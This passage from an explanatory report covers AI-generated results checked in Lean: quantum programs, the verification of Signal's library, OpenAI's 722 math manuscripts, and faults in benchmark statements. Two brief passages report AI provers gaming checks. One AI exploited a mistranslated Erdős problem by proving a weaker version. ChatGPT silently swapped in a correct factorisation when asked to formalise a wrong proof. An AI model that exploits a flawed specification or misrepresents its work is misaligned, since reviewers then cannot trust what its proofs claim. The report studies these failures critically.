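These baselines are harder to beat than KernelBench's, which is PyTorch with TF32 switched off. For the enzyme, the researchers started from the best published resource estimate, 2.26 × 10¹², and halved it by adding other people's later improvements before making the comparison. Compared with the published figure, the reduction would have been about fivefold.

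### What "cost" assumes

The formula for a program's resource use counts T gates and leaves out many others, such as CNOT gates, because they require far fewer resources on error-corrected machines. A Toffoli gate counts as four T gates. If a program branches after a measurement, the formula uses the branch with the highest count. For the fusion problem, it also leaves out preparing the initial state and reading the result, which the researchers consider negligible.

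Multiplying qubits by T gates makes sense for a machine that performs T gates one after another at a fixed rate. The number of T gates then determines how long the program runs, and the number of qubits determines how much of the machine it occupies. On hardware that can perform many T gates at once, or store idle qubits with few resources, another program might be better. Still, all three programs in the table use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they score lower than those baselines under any formula that depends only on those two numbers and rises with both.

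### What the proofs leave open

Lean has checked that the enzyme program estimates the energy levels of a particular model, but not that the model describes the enzyme well. The model includes 58 orbitals (regions that electrons can occupy). Ordinary computers can already calculate its energies accurately, but chemists still don't know the energy order of some of the enzyme's states, because the orbitals left out of the model affect the energies by more than the tiny difference between those states. Running the verified program perfectly on a quantum computer wouldn't determine the order either.

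The proofs also treat every gate as an exact mathematical operation, but real gates make errors. The specifications do not yet cover the physical layout of the qubits or the error-correcting codes that would control those errors. A flaw in Lean's proof checker, like the one found in July 2026, could in principle let a false proof through.

The theorems about resource use prove only upper bounds, like the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme, so a program that uses fewer resources may exist. The specification can also exclude better solutions, as the one for the enzyme did by fixing how the program represents the Hamiltonian.

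More is known about *unstructured search*, another of the five problems, in which a program looks for marked items in a list of N. The agents' programs look up several items at once and find all the marked ones in up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than the best published methods. The theorems about these programs cover every sufficiently large list whose length is a power of two. Mathematicians have proved that the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to √N, so a better program could reduce only the constant factor.

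An accepted solution may be an incomplete list of instructions. The photochemistry program needs 3,326,848 rotation angles. Its proof shows that suitable angles exist and gives an upper limit on the number of T gates they require, but it doesn't give their values. An efficient method for computing them is known, but nobody has yet used it for a program of this size. The baseline also lacks values for its angles.

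### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A week before the quantum results, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system whose agents search for proofs that existing software meets a specification, without changing the software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes applying the system to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

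The proof is about machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. A proof about the source code would leave open whether the compiler had translated it correctly. Working with the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still relies on the processor matching its formal description of each instruction.

The agents proved ten theorems, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). One establishes *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. Another establishes *post-compromise security*, which means conversations become secure again after an attacker loses access to a device.

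These theorems assume that the cryptographic operations are secure. They don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or attacks that measure a device's timing or power use. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, so the agents didn't verify all of libsignal.

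The agents found no new flaws in this code. To check that the system could detect real flaws, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the library. In both cases, the agents proved the altered version insecure. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had missed a proof.

AI models also helped write the specifications, and Lean cannot check whether a specification means what was intended. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification.

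### How much proof costs

The Signal project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the processor description. Nobody has to read the rest to know that the proofs are valid, although the agents marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured more closely how much a reviewer has to read for nine known quantum algorithms. Their largest example, an attack on a widely used type of encryption key, depends on 309,481 lines of Lean. A reviewer has to read about 280 of those lines (0.09%) if they already trust the shared framework, and about 4,400 (1.41%) if they don't. These figures are a poor measure of how hard the reading is, and one wrong definition in those 280 lines could make the theorem worthless.

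Long proofs also slow down a search. In the quantum project, a new solution normally had to reduce resource use by at least 5% to enter the wiki, so that teams didn't waste effort adapting to small changes. The researchers accepted smaller reductions if the Lean code was at least 20% shorter, because the files had become long enough to strain the agents' memory and slow down Lean.

For software in general, the main obstacle is still computing power. VPNLab.io reports that Google called the Signal method computationally demanding, and that Chaudhuri saw "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

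## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: stating how each result was checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open mathematics problems, written by a model it had not released. The quantum search accepted no program without a Lean proof, but many of these manuscripts had no Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, reports that about 45% included some. A computer has therefore checked the proofs of some theorems line by line, while others depend entirely on the model's written argument.

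### One prompt per result

A single prompt to a single AI agent, rather than a long evolutionary loop, produced most of these results, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and checking came afterwards. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

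TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

Readers need to know how many attempts failed because, as with GPU kernels, results that pass an imperfect check are less reliable when few candidates are right. If 350 of 4,000 arguments were right and reviewers caught 99% of the wrong ones, nearly one in ten of the accepted results would be false. The number of attempts makes no difference with a sound proof checker, because it never accepts an invalid proof.

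### Withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs, and others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

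Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a poor estimate of the error rate, because they include only fatal errors found within a day.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had checked the manuscripts without Lean code. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI warns in the repository's notes that these results may contain errors and that the level of verification varies. On 12 November, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on many of the manuscripts with Lean code, but saw no reason to expect failures.

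### Lean code for a different theorem

The most important test is to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations.

Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for another manuscript, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same problem.

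A proof check can also cover only some of the claimed results. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof of a counterexample. The counterexample is an *exotic sphere*, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a public build report as evidence that Lean accepted the proof for one sphere. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

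### A mistranslated condition

Even a formal statement that looks like the right theorem can mean something else. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and failed attempts will eventually lead someone to the error. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

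Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe one in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI provers. The problem is about infinite words made of the letters a and b. A *period* of such a word is a distance by which you can shift it without changing it. For example, the word …ababab… has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, and its smallest period is 2. The problem concerns words with smallest period N, which CombiBench expressed as two conditions:

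- N is a period of the word.
- No natural number less than N is a period of the word.

Shifting a word by 0 never changes it, so 0 counts as a period of every word. This means no word can meet the second condition when N is positive, so Lean would accept a proof that every such word has the required property, or even that 0 equals 1 for every such word. Adding "positive" before "natural number" repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

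Subtraction causes similar trouble, because Lean rounds negative results up to 0 when it subtracts natural numbers. One problem in the FormalMath collection compares the values of a² + 1 with those of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers:

| a or b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
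| b² − 4b + 5 in the Lean version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In ordinary arithmetic, the second formula gives every value of the first, and also 1. In the Lean version, the second formula never gives 2, and all its values are also values of the first.

### How common such faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks. The versions contain about 10,000 problems in total, counting a problem once for each version it appears in. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Most concern risky patterns, such as a possible division by zero, which may be harmless. For 398 of the warnings, the software produced a proof that something was wrong, for example a counterexample to the stated theorem. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398.

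These faults can lower or raise an AI prover's score. The researchers corrected by hand 20 problems that were impossible as stated. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

An AI prover can also find and exploit such a weakness. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's questions by proving a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof. This was an evaluator exploit even though the proof checker worked correctly.

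LLMs can help look for mistranslations, but people still have to check their warnings. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Newer models may do better. These rates also come from benchmarks in which LLMs translated many of the statements in bulk, so we can't infer from them how many of OpenAI's 290 theorems have a faulty statement.

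### A correct theorem with a different written proof

When the formal statement is right, a Lean proof shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the proof in the paper is correct, because the two proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the original proof would have been misled.

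Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of that paper solves an equation with a given input function and bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m in terms of the input's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because its bound uses the input's derivatives up to order m + 5.

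The difference comes from how the two proofs sum an infinite series. Both split the input into waves, and solving the equation uses one derivative. The paper then uses three more to make the series converge, while the Lean code uses four. Bastounis and colleagues also found a later estimate where the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The extra derivative therefore doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, because only the written proof supports the version with m + 4.

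The paper also proves that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Xena points out that an expert can usually tell whether a particular formal statement matches a theorem, which is much less work than comparing whole proofs.

### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

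Checking a formal statement is harder when it depends on long definitions. Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, nobody its writer had met claimed to have checked all the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional groups on the list. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom proved it.

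This argument works well for some errors, such as a definition that describes the wrong group. The list would then be missing a real group, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The argument fails when a definition is too broad. If "sporadic group" accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October reached a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of shared libraries.

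### Checking the code

Some tests of a Lean proof are mechanical. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* calls for a complete repository that specifies the versions of Lean and its libraries, because code that works with one version may fail with another. The repository must compile, the build must include the file with the main theorem, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms.

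Compiling a formal proof can take a large computer. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A tool called *comparator* automates much of the checking. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a "challenge" file without a proof, and the prover supplies a second file that includes one. According to a copy of the tool's instructions on ecosyste.ms, a successful run guarantees that the second file proves the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that Lean's proof checker accepts it. The Lean Language Reference calls this the gold standard for proofs from an untrusted source.

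The guarantee depends on the challenge file stating the right result. The file for manuscript 194 contains Corollary 5.4, so comparator could accept the proof without bringing Lech's conjecture any closer to verification. A person has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one, as with the specifications for the quantum programs.

### What mathematicians ask AI companies to publish

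A week before the release, AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without payment, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. The group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result follow the usual path of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal for peer review and giving talks about it.

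For results that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asks the company to publish:

- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- a formal proof where possible, with a challenge file for comparator, and otherwise a clear statement of how much is formalized;
- how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

It also wants companies to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls and that keep a record of every change.

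OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published figures on attempted problems and estimates of the computation used, but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and said it was looking for alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

An earlier OpenAI release was easier to assess. In August 2026, the company published solutions to ten open problems, with a file that names twelve main results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the file gives the exact Lean theorem and the axioms for each result, so a reader checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which shows that human peer review had not begun.

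### A scale for reporting results

The same kind of labelling would help with kernels, packing rules and new mathematical objects. Five labels cover most of the claims that a generate-and-evaluate search produces:

| Label | What it supports | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | The candidate got this score on these cases | The candidate, the evaluator's code, the test cases, the baseline's settings and the number of candidates tried |
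| Tested on fresh cases | The candidate should do about as well on similar cases | All of the above, the source and number of the new cases, and any earlier use of them |
| Exactly checked witness | An object with the stated property exists | The object in exact form, a short separate checker, and any theorem that links the object to a larger claim |
| Proof read by experts | The theorem holds, as far as the readers can tell | The full proof, who read which parts, the results it depends on, and a record of corrections |
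| Machine-checked proof of a reviewed statement | The formal statement is true, and named people agree that it is the intended one | The Lean repository, the challenge file, the axioms, the hardware needed to compile it, and who reviewed the statement and definitions |

The scale is a synthesis, not an established standard. The first three rows draw on cases such as Sakana's kernels, FunSearch's packing rule and the 512-vector cap set, and most entries in the last two come from AGMAI and the Lean community. The list of dependencies reflects the sign error that invalidated three manuscripts at once.

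The order is only a rough guide to certainty. A cap set that anyone can check in a fraction of a second is more certain than a 100-page proof that two experts have read. But the cap set shows only that one object exists, while the proof may cover infinitely many cases.

A verdict from an LLM reviewer counts as a score on this scale, because the reviewer may accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. A manuscript without Lean code therefore starts at "scored" at best, and moves up when an expert has read the proof. The label "machine-checked" needs the qualifier "of a reviewed statement", because Lean accepts a valid proof even if the statement is about words that don't exist.

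Each claim needs its own label, because a manuscript often contains several. In manuscript 194, Corollary 5.4 could qualify as machine-checked once an expert has reviewed its formal statement, but Lech's conjecture could not. For the exotic spheres, the label for the single counterexample would not cover the claim that there are infinitely many. AGMAI suggests publishing data that link each passage of a paper to the matching Lean code, which would make these labels easy to assign and reveal differences between the two, such as the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6.

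Machine-checked proofs still need expert readers. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He doesn't claim to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. A result can be labeled both machine-checked and expert-checked, and the second label shows that somebody understands the argument.

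### "Proved optimal" as a separate claim

None of the five labels means that a solution is the best possible, so the proof of a matching bound needs a separate label. For sorting networks on 11 numbers, researchers should publish the certificate for the lower bound. The two-week search behind the 20-instruction minimum for sorting four numbers has no certificate, so the researchers should publish the search code and an argument that its shortcuts never discard every shortest program.

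If the bound and the solution don't match, both numbers are still worth publishing. For the kissing number in dimension 11, the record arrangement has 604 spheres and the upper bound is 868, so the arrangement is the best known but hasn't been proved optimal.
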